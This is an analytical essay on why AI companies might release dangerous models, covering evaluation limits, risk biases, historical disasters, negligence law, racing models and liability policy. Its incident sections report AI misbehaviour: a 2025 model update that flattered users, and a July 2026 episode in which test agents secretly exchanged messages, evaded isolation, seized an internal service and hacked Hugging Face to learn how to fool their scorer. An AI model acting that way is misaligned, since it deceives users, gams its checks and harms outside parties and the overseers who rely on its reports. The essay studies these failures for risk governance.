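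Assessments of whether AI can automate research have had similar problems. By February, Anthropic's models had passed most of its tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer show the limits of the models' abilities. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to argue that the risk was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

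Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for the August report. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So even with far better access, an outside evaluator could not confirm that models nearly four months old had been below a threshold meant to give advance warning.

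### Old warnings

Some people reply that developers have no right to be surprised, because others described the main dangers long ago. Kasirzadeh lists several of these early warnings. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 about machines dominating humanity, and Alan Turing warned around 1950 that they might eventually take control. In 1960, Norbert Wiener cautioned against giving machines purposes that don't match what people want. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that the makers of the first superintelligence might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to destroy humanity.

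A company can't use these warnings to decide which model to hold back. Butler's warning applied as much to every harmless machine of the following century as it will to a dangerous one. People can also know about a warning without believing it. The superforecasters in 2022 spent months discussing extinction from AI, and most still thought it very unlikely.

But even vague warnings mean that a company shouldn't treat an unknown risk as a small one. If a company thinks that the risk from a release is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, it should act as if the risk is about 5%, which is slightly above the 4.8% break-even point in the earlier example. The case for waiting is stronger still if more testing could show which figure is right.

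The reply is most convincing when applied to people who already believe the warnings. Suppose a developer thinks that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and knows that tests may not reveal a dangerous model. If the developer releases a model that causes a disaster, they may be surprised by how or when the harm came, but releasing it would be closer to deliberate risk-taking than to a failure of foresight.

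## How people and organisations miss risks they could have seen

Before many disasters, someone had evidence of the danger but misread it, played it down or never passed it on. Better judgement or better organisation could have prevented these failures, unlike those that come from the limits of prediction.

### Biases in judging risk

Davies and Roy-Stang, in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), review the mental habits most likely to distort decisions about AI. The main experiments on these habits used students and members of the public rather than AI developers, and some have held up much better than others.

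Optimism is one plausible reason people miss risks. Surveys repeatedly find that most people think they are less likely than their peers to get cancer or crash a car, and an AI company might likewise think its own models are safer than other companies' models. But the psychologists Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn pointed out in 2011 that this pattern can appear without any bias. Suppose 5 people in 100 will get a disease and everyone knows their own fate. The average risk is 5%, so 95 people will correctly say theirs is below average, and the group will look far too optimistic.

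The evidence for the illusion of control is weaker. In a 1975 experiment by Ellen Langer, people who had picked their own $1 lottery ticket wanted $8.67 on average to sell it, while people who had received one without choosing it wanted $1.96. A 1996 review of 53 experiments also found that people overestimate their control over chance events. But in 2021 Klusowski, Small and Simmons reported 17 experiments with more than 10,000 participants, in which choosing rarely made people feel more likely to win. Developers may still overestimate their control over AI, but Langer's experiment is poor evidence that they do.

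People also respond too little to the scale of a harm. Davies and Roy-Stang cite a survey in which people said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. Other surveys have usually found more sensitivity to scale, though often less than seems justified. If concern rose by only 10% with each hundredfold increase in a disaster's size, as in the bird survey, people would be only a third more worried about a disaster a million times larger.

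Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing project because you chose it. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students decided how much research money to give a company's struggling division. Those who had picked the division gave it about $13 million, compared with about $9 million from those who had inherited it. A 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues supports the general finding. These results suggest that the team that built a model is the wrong group to decide whether to abandon it.

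Davies and Roy-Stang also describe errors in combining probabilities. People would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red than on drawing one at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red. The first bet has a 48% chance of winning, and the second has a 52% chance. Someone who makes this mistake about AI will underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely accidents happens.

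Researchers have also replicated a related mistake, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the original experiment 85% of people made this mistake, and in a later one 58% did. In the later experiment, the rate fell to 33% when people could earn a little money for the right answer, and to about 17% when they could consult two others. This is mildly encouraging for companies, where groups usually make the big decisions, but colleagues who all own shares in the company may not correct each other much.

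These biases can make people overestimate risks as well as underestimate them. Davies and Roy-Stang note that a film about killer robots can make AI seem more dangerous than it is, while having no extinction to remember can make it seem safer than it is. A list of biases therefore doesn't show whether developers worry too little.

### How a warning sign becomes normal

An organisation can miss a danger even if its staff are careful. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986 because cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its boosters, and hot gas leaked through. Engineers had first found O-ring damage in 1981. The design allowed for no such damage, but they studied it and concluded that the joint had a margin of safety, so the flights continued. Each safe return made the damage look more ordinary, and when worse damage appeared, it seemed only slightly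 beyond what they had already accepted.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though many people had assumed they knowingly broke them to keep to their schedule. Schedule and budget pressures had shaped what everyone came to see as normal. On her account, the launch was closer to a failure of foresight than to a deliberate gamble.

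The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, and the company's own managers overruled them. The discussion of past temperatures had focused on flights with damaged O-rings, and those flights showed no clear pattern. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also considered the flights without damage. All four launches with joints at 17°C or colder had suffered damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. NASA and its contractor had these records before the launch, so they could have recognised the danger.

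### Accidents that no one person could foresee

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents, however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault spreads before anyone has time to understand it.

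One of the main examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but its light in the control room went out as if the valve had closed, because the light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was minor, but together they melted part of the core.

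Adding safeguards helps less than people might expect if a single fault can disable them all. If three safeguards each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that disables all three, the chance that all three fail rises to about 1 in 1,000.

Perrow's critics point to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled but have run for long periods with few serious accidents. Perrow's theory also doesn't include an accident rate. An accident that will happen "eventually" could happen next year or in two centuries, and that difference matters a lot for a decision about AI.

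### The flattering model of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that led ChatGPT to flatter its users. ChatGPT praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and on 2 May it published an account of its mistakes, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company launched the update on the strength of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision.

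The good numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed. One change in the update was to reward the model when users clicked a thumbs-up button, and people often like answers that agree with them. Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Asking users whether they liked the new model was therefore a check with the same fault as the training it was checking, as in Perrow's argument.

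Still, OpenAI's decision to launch despite its testers' unease is less damning than it looks in hindsight. If expert testers feel uneasy about half of all launches and nearly all of those turn out fine, ignoring them once isn't obviously careless. To know how much weight to give this hunch, OpenAI would need a record of how often past ones were right. It said afterwards that such concerns could block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

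### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran the tests in an isolated environment and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents running on the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. KQED reported that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its tests.

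*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, so they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

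The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the records. They looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit. The best evidence about earlier warnings is therefore the technical report OpenAI published about itself.

| When | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a shared message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still exchanging messages in late June |
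| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents that were using a message board and probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal software service, which had crashed | OpenAI took the service offline, made fixes and restarted the tests on 7 July |

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, through a flaw that OpenAI didn't know about and so couldn't have fixed. But staff had already seen agents cooperate, evade limits and seize control of a system, and each of these was a reason to expect another attempt.

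The information was also scattered. OpenAI writes that some staff had seen the message board in May and June, but that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents didn't know about it or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The company admits that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

Normalisation may also have played a part. OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a common problem in training and evaluation, and people who see agents cheat every week may stop finding it alarming. But Vaughan needed years of documents and interviews to establish that this had happened at NASA. We can't tell from a short timeline whether the on-call staff in June had grown used to such behaviour, were short of time or misjudged the situation.

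Outsiders had seen related behaviour too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic had reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* argues that the attack took no more hacking skill than people already knew the models had.

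In an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader wrote that people had long predicted ruthless, deceptive behaviour in pursuit of arbitrary goals. But the reader had not foreseen that agents would recruit others to risk their own tasks for the good of the group, or that this would happen in 2026.

### What "foreseeable" means in law

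California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign that staff understood would be deliberate risk-taking, while missing it would be a failure of foresight. Bonta also blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

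In negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised a real risk of it, even if nobody predicted it and it was unlikely. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, rather than the exact sequence of events. A developer could therefore be negligent without having imagined 700 cooperating agents, if a reasonable developer would have realised that hacking agents might get out and attack someone.

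Judges can disagree about whether even the same event was foreseeable. In 1951, the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and sparks from welding set it alight. The Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for Australia, ruled in 1961 that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the fire. In 1966, after hearing different evidence in a second case about the fire, it ruled that the ship's engineer should have recognised a small risk, and that the risk was worth preventing because stopping the spill would have been easy.

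Someone who could have foreseen a harm is negligent only if they also failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 American case, Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that pausing OpenAI's tests for two weeks would have cost $2 million and that a break-in would do $100 million of harm. On Hand's test, OpenAI should have paused if the pause would have lowered the chance of a break-in by more than 2 percentage points. The $100 million includes harm to outsiders, which a company would leave out if it counted only its own losses.

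In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesman as saying that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. In a negligence case, that argument could hurt OpenAI as much as help it, because if every lab had identified the problem, a reasonable developer would have known about it. Common practice also isn't a complete defence. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few owners supplied them at the time.

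However, California is suing under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so the court may never apply the negligence test. Whichever law applies, people who know an outcome tend to think it was obvious beforehand. In a 1995 experiment, Kamin and Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should take precautions against a flood and asked others, who knew that the flood had happened, whether the city had been negligent not to. Three-quarters of the first group thought the risk too small to justify the precautions, but most of the second group found the city negligent. Davies and Roy-Stang recommend keeping records of what people expected at the time. The alerts from May to July are useful because they show what OpenAI's staff knew before hindsight could affect anyone's account.

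### When a warning changes the outcome

Observers can also make the opposite mistake and expect people to do nothing about a danger they can see. Stefan Schubert called this "sleepwalk bias". Before the year 2000, for example, many people feared that computers would fail because they stored years as two digits. Programmers spent years fixing the problem, and little went wrong. (How much would have gone wrong without them is still in dispute.)

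Forecasting a disaster may help prevent it, as the essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* explains. Suppose that governments will act only if experts put the risk of a disaster at 20% or more, and that acting cuts the risk from 30% to 10%. Neither 30% nor 10% can then be an accurate forecast once it is announced. If the experts announce 30%, governments act and the risk falls to 10%. If they announce 10%, governments do not act and the risk stays at 30%.

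This problem disappears if the response grows smoothly with the forecast. Suppose the risk is 40% if nobody worries, and falls by 6 percentage points for every 10 points that experts announce. A forecast of 25% then lowers the risk by 15 points to 25%, so the forecast is correct. The essay suggests the simpler solution of publishing two forecasts. In the first example, experts could say that the risk is 30% if governments do nothing and 10% if they act.

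The evidence for sleepwalk bias is mostly examples, and counterexamples are easy to find. People saw overfishing and climate change coming, for instance, and did too little about them. Nobody can tell how common the bias is without a fair sample of past warnings.

The calls for pacing in 2026 showed that the AI industry would respond to a serious incident. People had been warning about AI for a decade, but it was only within days of OpenAI's disclosure of a break-in that more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed a petition. Sam Altman, who had long championed fast progress, called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios, and later said that AI development might have to slow to give society time to adapt.

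But the companies have since done much less than their statements would suggest. Lifland estimates that the longest announced delay in training postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days. A warning can prevent a disaster only if people see it, have enough time to respond and can act together.

The break-in was easy to see because the victim, another company, noticed the attack and announced it. The signs in May and June were visible only inside OpenAI, so nobody else could be alarmed by them.

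There may also be little time to act on a warning. The first attempt by an OpenAI agent to get around its limits came on 8 May, nine weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. After scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, governments took more than two years to agree on a treaty. A treaty that took that long would come far too late if a catastrophe followed its first public warning within nine weeks.

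Coordination is the hardest condition to meet. A bank that fixed its computers before 2000 protected itself regardless of what other banks did, but an AI company that slows down alone may lose its lead and still face the danger its rivals create. Governments also have reasons to hesitate. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market now depends on optimism about AI.

Schubert's argument therefore offers some hope about dangers that come with a clear public warning years ahead, but much less about sudden ones. It also makes AI researchers' estimates of the risk harder to interpret. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe may mean the risk if companies carry on as they are, or the risk after everyone has reacted to the next frightening incident. Researchers who agree about how dangerous the technology is could give an alarming figure for the first and a low one for the second.

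## How the causes combine and how much each contributes

If several companies could each build a dangerous system, a misjudgement by just one of them could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The presence of rivals therefore increases the risk from errors of judgement, even if competition doesn't lead any company to cut corners.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group in which any member can carry out a project that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone, and each goes ahead if it believes the project will do more good than harm. Their judgements are unbiased but imperfect. A harmful project goes ahead if even one member overrates it badly enough, so the outcome depends on the group's highest estimate, not the average. The name "unilateralist's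 curse" echoes the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose the project's true value is −1 and each estimate contains a normally distributed random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An actor then goes ahead only if its error is above 1, which happens about 16% of the time. If five actors make independent errors, the chance that they all hold back is 42% (0.84^5), so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%. With ten actors, it rises to 82%.

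Five actors who never made mistakes would not carry out this project. A single fallible actor would do so 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five would is 58%. The extra 42 percentage points arise only because there are several actors and each can be wrong. If the project were good, with a true value of +1, having several actors would help, because a lone actor would wrongly hold back 16% of the time but at least one of five would almost always go ahead.

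The curse also applies in reverse when everyone has to agree. If five governments must all approve a treaty with a true value of +1, the same errors give a 58% chance that at least one wrongly refuses.

In one historical case, rivalry and a misjudgment of the rival together led a scientist to share a dangerous idea. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this triggered Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

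Rendall and colleagues suggest that the unilateralist's curse may apply to AI, so that the least cautious actor determines the outcome. The fit is imperfect because, in the original model, the project is equally good or bad whoever carries it out, whereas some AI companies believe a powerful system would be safer in their own hands.

Rivals' errors can also push a well-informed company into going ahead. In the assurance game described earlier, a company should be careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back. Suppose the same threshold applies with several rivals, any one of which can make the others' restraint useless by going ahead, and each has a 16% chance of doing so by mistake. A company with two rivals can be 71% sure that both will hold back. With three rivals it can be only 60% sure that all will, so it goes ahead even though it has judged the danger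 correctly.

### A cure that competition spoils

*The Unilateralist's Curse* assumes that people act on their own first judgement. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that fully rational people wouldn't. A scientist deciding whether to publish a risky paper can reason that the choice matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case, the others probably think publishing is a bad idea, which is a reason for the scientist to doubt their own view.

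In the essay's example, 15 scientists each have a 75% chance of judging a paper correctly. If they all trust their own judgement, a harmful paper has a 99% chance of appearing. If they are fully rational, each acts on a favourable judgement only about 15% of the time, which by the essay's formulas lowers the chance to 43%. A majority vote would lower it to about 2%. Bostrom and colleagues had already described this kind of fully rational reasoning, but they doubted that real people could manage it.

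A race makes it even less likely that they would. The fact that nobody else has gone ahead is a warning to the scientist, but a company that wants to be first may see it as an opportunity, because the whole prize is still available.

### Shared mistakes and chosen optimists

AI companies hire similar people and run similar tests, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. The table shows how shared mistakes change the example with five actors and a true value of −1. In the second row, half of the variance in each actor's error is common to all five.

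| Errors | At least one of five goes ahead | A majority of five votes to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 3% |
| Half shared | 41% | 11% |
| Entirely shared | 16% | 16% |
| Independent, but everyone also overrates the project by 0.5 | 84% | 17% |

Shared errors make it less likely that any developer goes ahead, because developers tend to be right or wrong together. But they also make agreement among developers much less reassuring. If five companies have all missed the same danger, one of them won't discover it by asking the other four.

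The last row could represent motivated belief. People who would profit from a project may persuade themselves that it is better than it is, and that bias can affect every company at once. Even without any bias, a private prize worth 0.5 to whoever goes ahead would have exactly the same effect on each company's decision, so an outsider who saw only the decisions couldn't tell greed from wishful thinking. With both the bias and the prize, each company would go ahead half the time, and at least one of five would do so 97% of the time.

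Optimists are also more likely to be in a position to decide. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought a project was bad may never have acquired the means to carry it out. Suppose 20 people consider founding a company to pursue a harmful project, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it is good. On average, about three of them will found one. If those three vote on whether to proceed, they will all vote yes, even though 17 equally well-informed people disagreed.

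Something similar might happen inside companies when worried employees leave, as Jacob Coxon and David Robinson did. But the evidence is mixed. Samuel Marks said that concern increases with seniority at Anthropic, whereas one would expect it to decrease if the company promoted its optimists.

### The price of a month's delay

The unilateralist's curse shows that error and rivalry can multiply each other, but not how much each one matters. The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies part of this. It models N companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable.

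Safety research continues at a fixed rate. A company that slows down therefore knows more about safety at each stage, but it also spends more months running dangerous systems. In the main case, the extra knowledge matters more, so delay reduces the total danger. A catastrophe at any company destroys the future earnings of every company.

Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period). If only one company delays by a month, only its own systems become safer. Those systems produce 1/N of the industry's hazard, so this reduces the cumulative hazard by V/N.

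A month's delay costs the company money in two ways. First, its earnings arrive a month later, which reduces their present value by the monthly discount rate, r. Second, the company becomes less likely to win the prize for commercial leadership. When the N companies are level, each has a 1/N chance of winning, and the delay lowers the company's chance by κ × (1/N) × (N − 1)/N, where κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds. If the prize makes up a share π of everything at stake in the industry, this lower chance costs the company a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N of what it expects to receive.

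The company accepts the delay if the benefit is at least as large as the two costs together:

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right side is the hurdle, the smallest reduction in danger that would persuade a company to wait another month. If a rule delayed every company by a month, the full reduction V would count and no company's odds of winning would change, so the hurdle would be only r.

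Gan uses three companies, a discount rate of 0.25% a month (3% a year), a κ of 0.075 and a prize worth half of everything at stake. These values give a hurdle of 8.25% a month, 33 times as high as under a common rule. Of the 8.25 percentage points, 7.5 come from the contest for the prize, 0.50 from the hazard that each company imposes on the other two, and 0.25 from discounting.

| | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
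|---|---|---|
| The companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| The companies coordinate | 69 months | 6% |

Coordination here means that the companies all move at the same speed, the one that maximizes their joint profits. This calculation leaves out the largest externality, harm to everyone else, so a planner who counted that harm would presumably accept less risk.

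### Why the order matters

The table seems to show that the contest causes most of the risk. Removing it lowers the risk from 75% to 12%. That is 63 of the 69 percentage points that coordination would remove, or 91%. The hazard that companies impose on one another accounts for the other 6 points.

But Gan also removes the two causes in the opposite order. If the companies still compete for the prize but each counts all the hazard its own research creates, the risk falls from 75% to 33%. Removing the contest then lowers it to 6%. In this order, the contest accounts for 27 percentage points, or 39% of the total reduction. Its average share across the two orders is 65%.

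The difference arises because a company that counts only a third of the hazard it creates has a hurdle three times as high for giving up any gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. So the contest adds 7.5 percentage points to the monthly hurdle when companies ignore the harm to one another, but only 2.5 when they count it. The other 5 points exist only when both causes are present, so any rule for assigning them to one cause is arbitrary.

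A common way to split a joint effect is to average each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. Economists call this average the Shapley value. The same method can divide the blame for a dangerous release among all four causes, though the average then covers 24 possible orders instead of two.

In the harder version of the opening example, waiting cost the company $50 billion with a rival and $5 billion without one. None of the four changes would have stopped the release alone, but any two would have, with one exception. Giving later years full weight and knowing the true risk would together have raised the expected loss only to $40 billion, which is less than the $50 billion cost of waiting.

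Now imagine making the four changes one at a time, in each of the 24 orders, and noting which one finally stops the release.

| Change | Orders in which it stops the release | Share of the blame |
|---|---|---|
| The company has no rivals | 8 | 33% |
| The company bears all the harm | 8 | 33% |
| It gives later years full weight | 4 | 17% |
| It knows the true risk | 4 | 17% |

In the original version of the example, where any single change was enough, each cause would get 25% of the blame. The company is just as impatient, mistaken and indifferent to outsiders in both versions, and only what it would lose by waiting differs. A share of blame therefore applies only to a particular decision, and may be quite different for the same company's next release. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly write that the interaction between different routes to catastrophe doesn't justify reducing them to one universal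 risk equation.

### An assumed speed

Gan's percentages describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research, and chose κ so that the model produced an 18-month takeoff.

This method attributes to the contest whatever the other causes leave unexplained. At the assumed speed, the hurdle has to be about 8.25% a month. Discounting and the hazard to rivals account for only 0.75 percentage points of that, which leaves about 7.5 points for the contest. If companies were actually hurrying because they were overconfident or because their investors were impatient, the model would still attribute their haste to the contest.

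If the discount rate were 15% a year (1.25% a month) instead of 3%, discounting and the hazard to rivals would account for 3.75 points of the hurdle, leaving 4.5 for the contest instead of 7.5. The companies would be going just as fast, but short-termism would get more of the blame.

The level of danger matters even more. Gan repeats the calculation for a case where the chance of catastrophe is 25% at full speed and about 4% with coordination. The contest then accounts for 69% of the difference if Gan removes it first and 20% if Gan removes it second, averaging 44%, so the harm that companies impose on each other becomes the larger cause on average.

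If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ can reproduce the assumed speed, because in this model discounting and indifference to rivals' losses make the companies go faster than that even with no prize for being first. AI researchers' median estimates of 5% to 10% are below 12%, but the surveys didn't ask specifically about a takeoff at full speed, where the risk should be higher.

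The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Each month of exposure to dangerous systems is then riskier, so slowing down is less worthwhile. If κ keeps its original value instead, the companies race as fast as they can.

### How large a mistake would do the same?

The companies in Gan's paper know exactly how dangerous their work is. The extension below, an illustration that is not part of the paper, shows how badly companies would have to misjudge the danger to go as fast as they do in the race.

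Suppose the companies perceive only a fraction m of the hazard. They then believe a month's delay removes mV instead of V, and accept the delay only if V is at least the old hurdle divided by m. To isolate the effect of this mistake, suppose also that the companies coordinate perfectly, so the old hurdle is 0.25% a month. The last column uses the risks Gan's model gives for each hurdle.

| Fraction of the hazard they perceive | Risk they would expect at full speed | Hurdle (% a month) | Real chance of catastrophe |
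|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 75% | 0.25 | 6% |
| 1/3 | 37% | 0.75 | 12% |
| 1/11 | 12% | 2.75 | 33% |
| 1/33 | 4% | 8.25 | 75% |

In the second row, the companies fail to see two-thirds of the hazard. The result is the same as when three companies see all of it but each ignores the two-thirds that falls on the others. To match the full effect of the race, the companies would have to see only one thirty-third of the hazard, and so believe that going at full speed carried a 4% risk when it carried a 75% risk.

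That is an enormous mistake if the true risk is 75%. If the true risk is 25%, they would still go at full speed if they believed it was about 4%, but they would be underestimating it by a factor of seven instead of 33. Many thoughtful people hold beliefs in this range, including the median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament, who put the risk at 3%.

Error alone does not explain well the conduct of people who give much higher figures. Suppose a perfectly coordinated industry expected a 25% risk at full speed, roughly in line with Dario Amodei's broader estimate, when the true risk was 75%. The hurdle would be about 1.2% a month, so the industry would still go much more slowly than in the race. Error better explains the conduct of companies whose leaders dismiss the danger.

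Now suppose that the companies race *and* perceive only a thirty-third of the hazard. They put as much computing power as they can into research, and the real risk is 81%. Correcting the mistake alone lowers the risk only to 75%, because they are still racing, and ending the race alone has the same effect, because they still think there is little to fear. Doing both lowers it to 6%. Anyone who evaluated just one of the remedies would conclude that it hardly worked.

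The importance of foresight also depends on how the risk of catastrophe enters a company's decision. In Gan's model, a company's own speed adds to the hazard, so a company that sees the danger more clearly has a reason to slow down. In Tan's model, the cancellation effect removes that reason, so correcting a mistake about the danger would achieve nothing until the race had ended. Information about rivals is different, because it could make teams less careful in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

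### What the experts were asked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts mentioned at the start, provides a rough check on the importance of racing. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, so the panel did not know about the break-in at Hugging Face or the later calls for pacing.

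One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", which the study defined as competition by developers or states in an AI "race" that makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. Its average severity was 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. The experts estimated that if governments and companies carried on as they were, competitive dynamics would have a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 (confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%).

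In a second scenario, governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7%, a larger proportional drop than for dangerous capabilities, which went from 21.5% to 12%. This might mean the experts thought races were relatively easy to restrain. One suggested that AI companies could jointly own an insurer that set minimum standards and policed its members. But the study didn't specify what the efforts were, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

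The 16.6% for racing isn't a share of the total danger, because the experts' figures for the 18 risks above 10% add up to more than 180%. The categories also overlap. One expert described competitive dynamics as "upstream" of many other risks, and another considered weak governance a direct cause of racing. If a company rushed out a model that then helped terrorists make a weapon, the same disaster could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, weapons and governance failure.

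The panel's ratings of racing also come from a fairly small group, because experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about and just 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. People who specialise in a risk may worry about it more than others do. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five chosen most often. Only nine people on the panel worked for frontier AI companies, so the study provides little evidence of what insiders think drives their decisions.

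These figures can't confirm or refute Gan's, because the survey used a much lower threshold for a catastrophe. The survey also had no categories for deliberate risk-taking, short-termism or failures of foresight. To estimate how much each of the four causes contributes, researchers would have to ask experts for the chance of catastrophe under all 16 combinations of causes, from none to all four. Asking only how much safer the world would be without competition would show the effect of removing competition while the other three causes remain, but not its effect after some of them have been removed.

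Events that change only one cause could provide better evidence than a survey. OpenAI's pauses after its two security incidents come close to testing foresight this way. Rivalry could be tested similarly if a company's main competitor dropped out, or a rule slowed every company, without any news about how dangerous AI was.

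## Which policies follow from which explanation

Choosing a policy usually means relying on an uncertain judgment about why a company might cause a catastrophe. The threat of a huge damages claim may restrain a company that would gamble with other people's lives, but not one that sincerely believes its model is harmless. A company that is racing would welcome a rule that slows every company, while one that thinks the gamble is worth taking would look for ways around it.

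### Making the gambler pay

When outsiders bear most of the harm, the usual remedy is to make the company pay for it. Under strict liability, which American courts apply to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, a company pays even if it was careful. Under negligence law, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a company that takes such care with each AI system has little reason to slow down as it builds ever more powerful ones.

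Amodei wants AI legislation to leave existing liability in place, so that companies that fail to take reasonable care have to pay even if they obeyed a statute. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own.

One reason is that no court can take more than a company has. The company in the opening example is worth $400 billion and would lose all of it in a disaster anyway, so an order to pay for the other $3.6 trillion of damage wouldn't change its decision. If humans went extinct, there would be no courts and nobody to compensate.

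Compulsory insurance partly solves this problem because the company pays the premium in advance, so it works even on impatient companies. In the example, finishing the tests would cost $6 billion, and the company put its expected loss from an early release at only $4 billion. Suppose it could release early only if it had insurance for $200 billion of harm to others. Even an insurer that shared the company's belief in a 2% risk would charge about $4 billion. Releasing early would then cost $8 billion in all, so the company would wait. An insurer that knew the true risk was 10% would charge $20 billion, and a company that had underrated the danger could learn something from that price.

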